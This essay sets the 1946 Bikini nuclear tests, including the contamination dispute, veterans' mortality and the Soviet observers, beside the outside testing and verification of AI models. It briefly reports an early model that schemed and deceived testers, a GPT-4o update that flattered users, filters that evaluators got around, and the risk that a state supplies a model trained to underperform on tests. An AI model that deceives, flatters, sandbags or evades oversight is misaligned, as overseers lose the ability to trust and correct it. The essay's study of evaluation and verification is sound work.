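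The monitors had assumed that plutonium would be wherever they detected fission products and would wash off along with them. But on the cruiser *Prinz Eugen*, samples from inner rooms contained plutonium even though gamma readings there were low enough to allow an eight-hour shift. A low Geiger counter reading therefore did not mean that a room was safe to work in.

### Warren and Blandy

Colonel Stafford Warren, a doctor who had run the Manhattan Project's medical section, was in charge of radiation safety. At first he was fairly hopeful. He wrote to his wife that the ships were still dangerous but that the crews were "making some headway", and he expected them to finish by 14 August.

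By 3 August he had changed his mind and recommended working only on lightly contaminated ships and beaching the worst ones until their radioactivity decayed. The task force seems to have kept cleaning all the ships. On 7 August he told Blandy that the crews could achieve nothing more without great risk of harm, and asked for the work to end by the 15th. Few of his instruments were still trustworthy, and his monitoring staff were at risk. On the cruiser *Salt Lake City*, four of the six monitoring staff had received too much radiation.

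Blandy agreed to slow the work but said it would continue "no matter how long it may take". His deputy ordered crews to keep cleaning ten ships that the Navy needed as targets for the third test. Many officers couldn't believe that a spotless deck was dangerous. The captain of the *New York* accused Warren's monitors of holding their counters too close to the deck. A safety officer on the *Prinz Eugen* complained that the ship's officers were indifferent to the rules and kept men aboard too long.

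The publicity may have made Warren's job harder. The Navy had hoped to repair the surviving ships and sail them home in triumph, which would have answered critics who called the fleet obsolete. On 6 August Blandy told his staff that any ship that sank more than 30 days after Baker would not count as sunk by the bomb. This suggests he was still thinking about the public tally, which gave him a reason to keep the ships afloat and the crews scrubbing them, although he also needed targets for the third test.

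On 9 August Blandy learned that Geiger counters could not detect plutonium. The next day he received evidence that plutonium was probably widespread on the target ships, and Warren showed him an image of a lagoon fish, made when radioactive material in its scales exposed a sheet of film. This laboratory evidence led Blandy to stop the clean-up that day.

Reporters played no part in this decision. Warren succeeded because he could speak to the commander directly, put his objections in writing and produce new evidence. If he had also had the power to stop the work, the sailors would probably have left the worst ships a week earlier.

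Blandy had some reason to doubt Warren's claims. Later studies suggested that Warren had overstated the danger, and some of his evidence about plutonium was indirect. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the military body that later studied the exposures, still called the halt "prudent and conservative". The mistake was to keep the sailors at work while the two men argued. If the Navy had stopped the work first and Warren had turned out to be wrong, it would have lost some time and perhaps a few old ships.

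### What the radiation did to the participants

The official exposure figures are low. About 6,300 of the 42,000 participants wore a film badge on at least one day, and none wore one every day. Of the 6,664 badges from August, 59% registered nothing. The highest recorded total was 3.72 rem, for someone working as a radiation monitor (one rem is roughly the effect of one roentgen of gamma rays). The annual limit for radiation workers in 1985 was 5 rem. The Defense Nuclear Agency used where ships had been and what people had done to estimate that those without badges received between zero and 1.7 rem, with about 93% below 0.5 rem.

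The General Accounting Office thought these figures were less certain than they looked. The badges could not reliably register less than 0.05 rem, so a man who received 0.04 rem one day, 0.02 the next and 0.03 on a third could have had zero recorded each time. Laboratories that later tested similar badges were sometimes wrong by a factor of two, and the task force had developed its film in the heat and humidity of a lagoon.

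Nobody had measured how much radioactive material the men breathed in or swallowed. The agency had estimated the inhaled dose by assuming a fixed ratio between plutonium and the radiation that its instruments could detect. The samples suggested that this ratio varied from place to place, so the plutonium estimate could have been too low by a factor of five or ten. The agency had not estimated how much the men swallowed or absorbed through open wounds. The Defense Department rejected most of these criticisms.

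The government used these uncertain estimates to decide veterans' disability claims. By June 1985 it had received about 500 claims related to Crossroads and approved none. In 1988 Congress dropped the requirement that veterans prove their exposure.

The best evidence about their health comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Mortality of Veteran Participants in the CROSSROADS Nuclear Test* (1996), which compared Navy participants with sailors who served at the same time but were not at Crossroads, adjusting for age and pay grade. Of the 73,704 men in the two groups, 22,847 had died by the end of 1992. A ratio of 1 in the table below means that participants died at the same rate as the comparison group.

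| Cause of death | All participants | Did not board target ships | Boarded target ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1.046 | 1.043 | 1.057 |
| All cancers | 1.014 | 1.010 | 1.026 |
| Leukaemia | 1.020 | 1.024 | 1.007 |

The participants' death rate was 4.6% higher than the other sailors' (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 7.4%). Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could easily explain the small differences in deaths from cancer and leukaemia.

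If radiation had caused the extra deaths, the roughly 9,000 men who boarded the target ships should have had a clearly higher death rate than the men who did not. Their rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiation should also have raised cancer deaths. Two types of lymphatic cancer were significantly more common causes of death among the boarders, but the researchers tested 44 causes, and about two such results would be expected by chance at the usual 5% standard.

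The way the government compiled its list of participants may also explain part of the excess. Some veterans joined the list by coming forward, and those who were ill had more reason to do so. The Institute of Medicine estimated that this self-selection could account for at most about half of the excess. It should also have raised the number of cancer deaths, because veterans often sought compensation for cancer.

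Radiation probably does not explain most of the 4.6% higher mortality, and nobody knows what does. The study does not rule out deaths from radiation. It used boarding a ship as a crude substitute for a measured dose, and its leukaemia result is compatible with anything from 25% fewer deaths to 39% more. If most doses were as low as the official estimates, even a study of this size would probably have missed any effect.

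### The Bikini islanders

The Bikinians had the most to lose from the tests but little say in them. On 10 February 1946, four days after the Navy began blasting channels through the reef, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the military governor, asked them to leave "for the good of mankind". He reported that their leader, Juda, had agreed at once and was proud to take part, but years later he said that the islanders had held a meeting first. One islander recalled, "we didn't feel we had any other choice but to obey the Americans." They probably had mixed reasons for agreeing, including gratitude to the Americans for defeating the Japanese and bringing food.

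On 6 March, the day before the move, Wyatt had the islanders re-enact their consent for a film crew. After at least seven retakes, Juda would still say only that they were willing to go and that everything was in God's hands. The Navy needed the recorded agreement for its publicity. Being filmed did not get the islanders a lawyer, a written promise of return or a way to refuse.

Food and water were scarce on Rongerik, and by early 1948 the islanders were badly malnourished. The National Security Archive notes that this was bad press for the Navy. The Navy moved them to Kwajalein that March and in November to Kili, an island about 400 miles south of Bikini with no lagoon for fishing. The bad press may have hastened their rescue from Rongerik, but the rescue came two years after they had left Bikini and did not return them there.

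In 1954 the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo contaminated Bikini far more heavily than Crossroads had. The American government declared the main island safe in 1968. Delgado describes how workers planted palms in rows and built concrete houses. Some families returned in the early 1970s. Officials had seriously underestimated how much contaminated coconut the families would eat, and in 1978 the government moved them out again after finding high levels of radioactivity in their bodies. Lawsuits in the 1980s led to a $75 million settlement and a $110 million trust for clean-up and resettlement. The islanders have never permanently resettled the atoll.

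### The cancelled third test

On 7 August 1946, while Warren was asking Blandy to stop the clean-up, General Groves asked the Joint Chiefs to cancel Charlie, the deep-water test planned for 1947. He argued that it would teach the military little, since the radioactivity would stay under water and cause few casualties. His main objection was that Los Alamos would have to send key staff to the Pacific when it should be designing better bombs and building up the stockpile.

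Blandy disagreed, but the Joint Chiefs accepted Groves's case, and Truman postponed the test indefinitely in early September. The contamination may also have made the decision easier, because crews were struggling to prepare the ten target ships. The recorded reasons do not include publicity. Critics had argued for months that the tests were wasteful, cruel and bad for diplomacy, but the series stopped because bomb designers were needed for other work. The Navy carried out a similar deep-water test off Mexico in 1955.

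### What gives an AI test result force

Like Warren, an outside evaluator of an AI model can usually warn the people in charge but not overrule them. Whether a bad result delays a release depends on the company's rules and the law.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability | The company |
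| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports | The company, though the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The company, though the state can seek fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
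| US federal and British testing agreements | Access for government evaluators, on agreed terms | The company |

A company's own threshold can work well when its managers take it seriously, because they can act before anyone outside knows about the problem. But they can also change it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" dangerous capability, but lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Anthropic once promised to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards for a more capable model. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals continued. The argument has some merit, but if companies act on it, their thresholds are least likely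 to hold when competition is most intense.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes such promises legally binding while they remain in force. Developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow the frameworks they publish or face penalties. The law does not penalize a company for having a weak framework, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

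The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later agreed to drop the ban and bring the law closer to California's. Critics of such bans say that courts and officials would struggle to define "unreasonable" when the tests are unreliable. That is a serious difficulty, but a company deciding whether to release its own model faces the same uncertainty and has a financial interest in releasing it.

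The EU gives a public authority the most power. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and reduce the risks it finds. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. Warren, by contrast, could appeal only to the commander whose operation he wanted to stop.

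Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves but have to explain them to the Commission's AI Office. The Act does not require a licence before release, so the Commission's strongest powers are likely to matter mainly once a model is on the market.

Voluntary agreements can give the American and British institutes good access, because a company has less reason to hide problems from a body that cannot punish it. But under these agreements, the company can still release the model no matter what the testers find.

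Internal deployment is harder for these rules to cover. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model to others. For internal use, the largest developers send California's emergency office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public does not see them. A company could use a model extensively between summaries.

### Outside tests that changed a model

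Outsiders with no legal power over a company have sometimes changed what it did. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic continued training and released a later version that it judged much improved. Apollo may not deserve all the credit, because Anthropic was also finding serious faults in early versions. But Apollo gave its advice while Anthropic could still change the model, and Anthropic published that advice in the system card.

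The American and British government institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. They found ways around early versions, and one of these led the company to redesign part of the system instead of only blocking that attack. Voluntary testing probably produces this kind of result most easily, because the company wanted the filters to work and could fix them without giving up the product.

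Other findings came after release but still did some good. In July 2025 the American institute found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has widened the coverage.

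### Warnings that came too late

A test can also identify a problem in time and fail to stop the release. Before OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that the release had been the wrong decision and that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. These testers worked with the company, so better access for outsiders would not have helped. They needed someone to give their doubts more weight, as Penney had.

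Sometimes the public receives the evidence only after people have begun using the model. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Anyone who found a fault in that report could only ask Google to correct a product already in use.

When a developer deploys a model internally, outsiders may not know there is anything to review. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and announced the model in April. Its own specialists checked the model for a day before the internal release, which is better than no check, but the check was very short and not independent. Similarly, when METR raised the possibility in its November review that July's models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the company had already been using them for months.

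A late warning is more useful if the company can undo the release. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model because the model ran on OpenAI's computers, although the company could not undo any harm the model's advice had already caused. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, just as the Navy could not wash the plutonium out of its ships. OpenAI asked for outside advice on gpt-oss while it could still have decided not to publish the weights.

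## Testing in front of rival states

One guest who watched Able and Baker was in charge of obtaining uranium for the Soviet atomic bomb. The United States had invited him, along with a Soviet physicist, in a group from the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was just starting to discuss how to control the new weapon.

A government might invite a rival to a test to reassure the rival that it means no harm, to deter the rival by showing off its power, or to let the rival verify a claim, such as that an explosion was no bigger than a treaty allows. An impressive explosion may be enough to deter the rival, and the host can keep the details secret. Verification needs a definite claim and measurements that the rival trusts, usually its own. Reassurance is harder to plan because it depends on what the rival already suspects, and an explosion big enough to deter the rival is likely to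 confirm those suspicions.

### Byrnes's objection and the six-week delay

The Truman administration wanted Crossroads to reassure and probably also to deter. To support its message that the tests were defensive, it invited foreign observers and journalists, according to the National Security Archive. Senior officers considered the bomb vital to "a position of paramount military power", and some officials may well have hoped the tests would strengthen the American position in negotiations with Moscow.

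Secretary of State James Byrnes had once hoped for something similar. In 1945 he told the physicist Leo Szilard that demonstrating the bomb might make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Europe. By the cabinet meeting of 22 March 1946, he feared that another display of American power could instead harden Soviet resistance to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a new American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He said at the meeting that he would like the tests postponed or never held.

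Truman postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July. His official statement said only that many members of Congress would be too busy to attend in May. TIME reported in 1946 that he had spent three days convinced that he should cancel the tests. He explained to the military that the ships might be needed elsewhere, perhaps in the Mediterranean. The Navy answered that the tests would use only two major ships from the active fleet, neither of them from the Atlantic. Then Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, warned that the administration's legislation might fail if some 60 congressmen left for the Pacific.

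TIME concluded that domestic politics had decided the matter, although the international situation had also been a major factor. Its account does not mention Byrnes, who had objected in private. Rayburn's warning may have been both a real reason for the delay and a convenient one, since Truman could announce it without admitting any doubt about the effect on Moscow. In the end, only 13 members of Congress watched Able.

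The delay did little for diplomacy either. On 14 June, the day Congress formally authorised the tests, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations commission. The Baruch Plan, a stricter version of the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal, would have put dangerous atomic activities everywhere under an international authority. No country could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. Able, originally scheduled for a month before Baruch spoke, exploded 17 days after.

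James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime leader of American weapons research, disagreed with Byrnes about how the Soviet government would react to American strength. He told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs". Conant was defending only the production of bombs, but the same reasoning supports testing them in front of invited observers.

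Events did not settle the argument. The United States kept its strength, as Conant wanted, and got no agreement. But the Soviet delegate had already made a rival proposal on 19 June, twelve days before Able, for countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. Moscow had known since December that the tests were coming, so the planned tests could have affected its position. But it also had a simpler reason to object to Baruch's terms, which left the United States as the only country with the bomb until the controls were in place.

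The arms race was under way before Crossroads. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and spies had already given Soviet scientists details of the design that the United States used at Nagasaki and later at Bikini.

### The observers on the *Panamint*

The 22 foreign observers travelled on the USS *Panamint* for several months, with little entertainment besides a film each night. An American memorandum, probably from the weeks between the two tests, describes the Soviet observers as full of "suspicion, bombast, wounded pride". Mikhail Meshcheryakov, the physicist, volunteered nothing, while Semyon Aleksandrov, the uranium official, was friendly and talkative within limits.

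Both rejected the Baruch Plan. When an American reminded them that the United States had promised to destroy all its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." From the *Panamint*, they could confirm that American bombs worked, which nobody had doubted since Hiroshima, but nothing they saw could have helped them decide whether to believe that promise. The United States kept the bombs' design and power secret, and two explosions are no evidence of what a country will do with the rest of its stockpile.

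Able seems to have been a weak deterrent. The Soviet observers' reports went into a memorandum for Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, whose comments on the first test recorded "general disappointment with the results of the explosion". Aleksandrov told Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American marine biologist, that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets". He added that the Soviets were not afraid and had "wonderful planes" that could easily bomb American cities. Galtsoff suspected a deliberate bluff, which would mean that Aleksandrov was using the American test to try to deter the United States.

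When the group reached San Francisco in August, Aleksandrov spoke to reporters about Soviet progress, but accounts of what he said conflict. By one account, he said that his country would soon have everything the United States had and would invite foreigners to a demonstration somewhere remote, such as Siberia. United Press reported that he said Moscow already had the bomb, which he denied. The Soviet consulate soon assigned someone to accompany him to New York.

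American officers used the voyage to gather intelligence. Colonel Edwin Black, a veteran of the wartime spy agency, the Office of Strategic Services, told a former colleague that his job was to "look after" the foreign observers. The American memorandum also reports that the French talked about the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his worry that people thought he told Moscow everything. Aleksandrov's remarks at Bikini led to a report that the Soviet Union lacked "workable high-grade deposits" of uranium. Fred Searls, a member of the civilian panel reviewing Crossroads, passed this on to Byrnes.

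A uranium shortage would have been very useful to know about, because uranium supply affected how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. But the source was a Soviet official who knew that Americans were listening. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb three years later, so anyone who took his remarks to mean that a bomb was far off was wrong.

The Soviet government learned from the trip too. Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report, which Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet bomb project, summarised for Stalin. Russia has published the summary but not the report. Wellerstein also counts a third Soviet visitor, Captain Abram Khokhlov, who came with the press and wrote for the periodical *Red Fleet*.

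Officials later cited Meshcheryakov's experience at Bikini as a qualification when they planned the first Soviet test, held in August 1949 with no foreign observers invited. Immediately after the explosion, Beria, who had insisted on copying the American design, reportedly telephoned Meshcheryakov and asked, "Was it similar to the American one?" Once satisfied, he said they could tell Stalin that the test had succeeded. The American invitation, meant to reassure and deter, had given Beria a witness who could help verify his own bomb. The comparison must have been rough, because Meshcheryakov had seen one bomb explode above a lagoon and another underwater, while the Soviet device stood on a tower in the steppe.

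### The Joint Verification Experiment

Soviet observers did not attend another American nuclear test until the late 1980s. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion under the Nevada desert on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

They had a dispute to settle over whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, as American officials had alleged. The limit came from a treaty signed in 1974 that neither country had ratified. The main test-ban treaty, signed in 1963, had left out underground explosions, which were the kind that required intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

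The accusation rested on earthquake recorders far from the explosion. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of its seismic waves, using a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constant *a* depends on the local rock. The hard, old rock at Semipalatinsk transmits the waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of *a* that is 0.3 too low. The estimate of *Y* will then be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal explosion of 100 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 250.

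A measurement close to the explosion avoids most of this problem. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and electrical pulses sent along the cable showed how quickly it shortened. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave at a given distance, so scientists who know the properties of the rock can work out the yield. American officials thought this method was accurate to within about 30%, and distant seismic estimates only to within about a factor of two. Many seismologists thought the officials were too pessimistic about the seismic estimates.

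The visitors brought their own equipment, and the host measured the same explosion, so the two sides could compare results. Both countries also recorded the two explosions at distant seismic stations. They could check the seismic estimates against the on-site measurements and correct the constant for each test site. Exchanging visits also helped, because each country had to grant the same access it demanded.

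| | Crossroads, 1946 | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to check | None that both sides had agreed on | The size of the explosion, for a treaty with a 150-kiloton limit |
| Role of the rival's scientists | Watching from a ship | Measuring with their own instruments |
| Power of the bomb | Secret from the guests | The quantity both sides measured |
| Return visit | None | A month later |

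None of this required either country to reveal how its bomb worked. The 1990 agreement that followed let the host install equipment to stop the visitors' cables from picking up signals about the bomb's design. The agreement also gave each side the right to take measurements near the other's explosions above 50 kilotons and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. With those rules in place, both countries ratified the treaty, which took effect in December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the two countries used their new rights much less than the negotiators had expected.

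The cable method worked only if the host announced the test and let the visitors in. Each country still needed seismic stations to detect secret explosions, and the experiment made the stations' readings easier to interpret.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment as a sign that intense rivals can work together on verification. That seems right, but the scientists in 1988 already had a treaty, a numerical limit and a physical quantity that both sides knew how to define, none of which exists yet for AI.

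### Joint tests among friendly governments

Government institutes already test AI models together, but not with those of rival states. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024, has members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not from China.

The network held its first joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how participants tested agents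 on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They identified the models only by letter and focused on testing methods rather than the agents' performance.

Some of their findings would matter a great deal if rivals ever tested a model together, because a rival could easily treat discrepancies as cheating where friendly institutes can treat them as technical problems. One model became less accurate when testers raised the setting that makes its answers more random, while another hardly changed. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13–40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed, which may have lowered their scores. AI models that graded the agents for fraud and leaks disagreed with human graders about a quarter of the time and were more lenient in most languages.

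The third exercise's published results do not name the models, so no one can use them to verify a claim about a particular model. But the exercise prepares for verification, as agreeing on the rock constant would have helped seismologists. In July 2026, the network completed its first shared guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to bring out a model's full ability and how to make results comparable. In a companion article, the Canadian institute recommends being as open as possible about methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the tests.

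National interests still matter even in this group. The American institute, CAISI (2026), announced in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

Two governments can also use tests to check companies' claims. The British and American institutes had begun to organise joint testing by late 2024. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists independent verification of companies' claims among the benefits of outside testing, but says that the science is too young to certify a model as safe. It is easier for friendly governments to verify a company's claims than for one government to verify another's, because the company is usually under the legal authority of at least one of the friendly governments, and neither is trying to hide a model from the other's military.

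### What a rival learns from a public display

A rival government can study a released AI model without an invitation. It can pay for access, or download the weights if the developer has published them, and run its own tests for as long as it likes. It can therefore learn far more about the model than Meshcheryakov could learn about the bomb from the deck of a ship.

When a model solves a hard problem in public, rival states learn that its developer can build something at least that capable. They cannot learn whether the developer has something better, because a country with a superior secret model could put on the same display. The same problem affects an argument published in Lawfare that if the United States and China each shared their best model with the other, neither could gain a decisive advantage. Either country could share an inferior model and keep the better one secret. The proposed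 solution is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else. That would work only if neither country could build a better laboratory in secret, so the credibility problem would shift from models to laboratories.

Public displays are therefore better suited to deterring a rival than to reassuring it. Most companies aim their displays at customers and investors, but foreign governments can watch too, and they may respond by working harder instead of backing off. The Franck Report predicted that the bomb would have this effect if there was no prospect of an international agreement. A report of a failed test would reassure a rival only if the rival believed that the developer had tried hard to succeed.

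### Checking a rival's claims about AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). A quick warning could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not help either country verify what the other said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments' talks will also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

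The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had suggested in July that the two countries share ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control, so that each could better check its own models. The proposal is modest and probably realistic, because a country can benefit from a better test without believing anything its rival says. Deciding what to share is difficult, since a detailed test of whether a model can help discover pathogens may itself be dangerous.

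Verifying a rival's model is much harder. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, first turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and caution that some of these methods are much more mature than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme in more detail. Countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and set up another data centre, checked by both sides, that could process secret information without revealing it.

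An AI counterpart of the 1988 experiment could use such a centre. Each country would supply a model and its own test, made up of secret questions, to run on computers that both had inspected. The computers would release only the scores, so neither country would see the other's weights or questions, just as neither had seen inside the other's bomb.

The scores would still be harder to interpret than a yield. The visitors would need evidence from the hardware in the other data centres that the model in the centre was the one their rival actually used. They would also need enough time and freedom to bring out the model's full ability, because the host could supply a model trained to do badly on dangerous tasks. And the two governments would have to agree on what score counted as too dangerous. Otherwise they would have the same trouble as the Army and Navy after Able, when each service judged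 the same ships by its own standard.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is fairly optimistic about the technical side. It compares three types of nuclear agreement with possible limits on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information, and starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. The article in War on the Rocks also favours starting with computing resources, because data centres and their power supplies are large and visible. This would be a useful check on how much computing a country uses for training, but it would not measure how dangerous the resulting model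 is.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

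- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

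Nothing in the proposal is meant to deter, and its openness about risks and incidents would mainly reassure. The independent checks could serve verification, but they would test whether a developer is managing its risks, not whether a government is keeping an agreement. Whether they would convince a rival state depends on who the experts are. American and Chinese officials might each doubt a verdict on the other country's model if it came from that country or one of its allies. The proposal does not yet specify who would choose the experts, what access they would have, or what would happen if they found a serious problem.

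The G20 at least includes China and Russia, unlike the testing network. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and the American government may be harder to persuade. Eleven days before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's objection was to global regulation, and his government had just begun talks with China about assessing models before deployment. Those talks may therefore produce the first checks that a rival would accept, as an agreement between two governments produced the rules of 1990.
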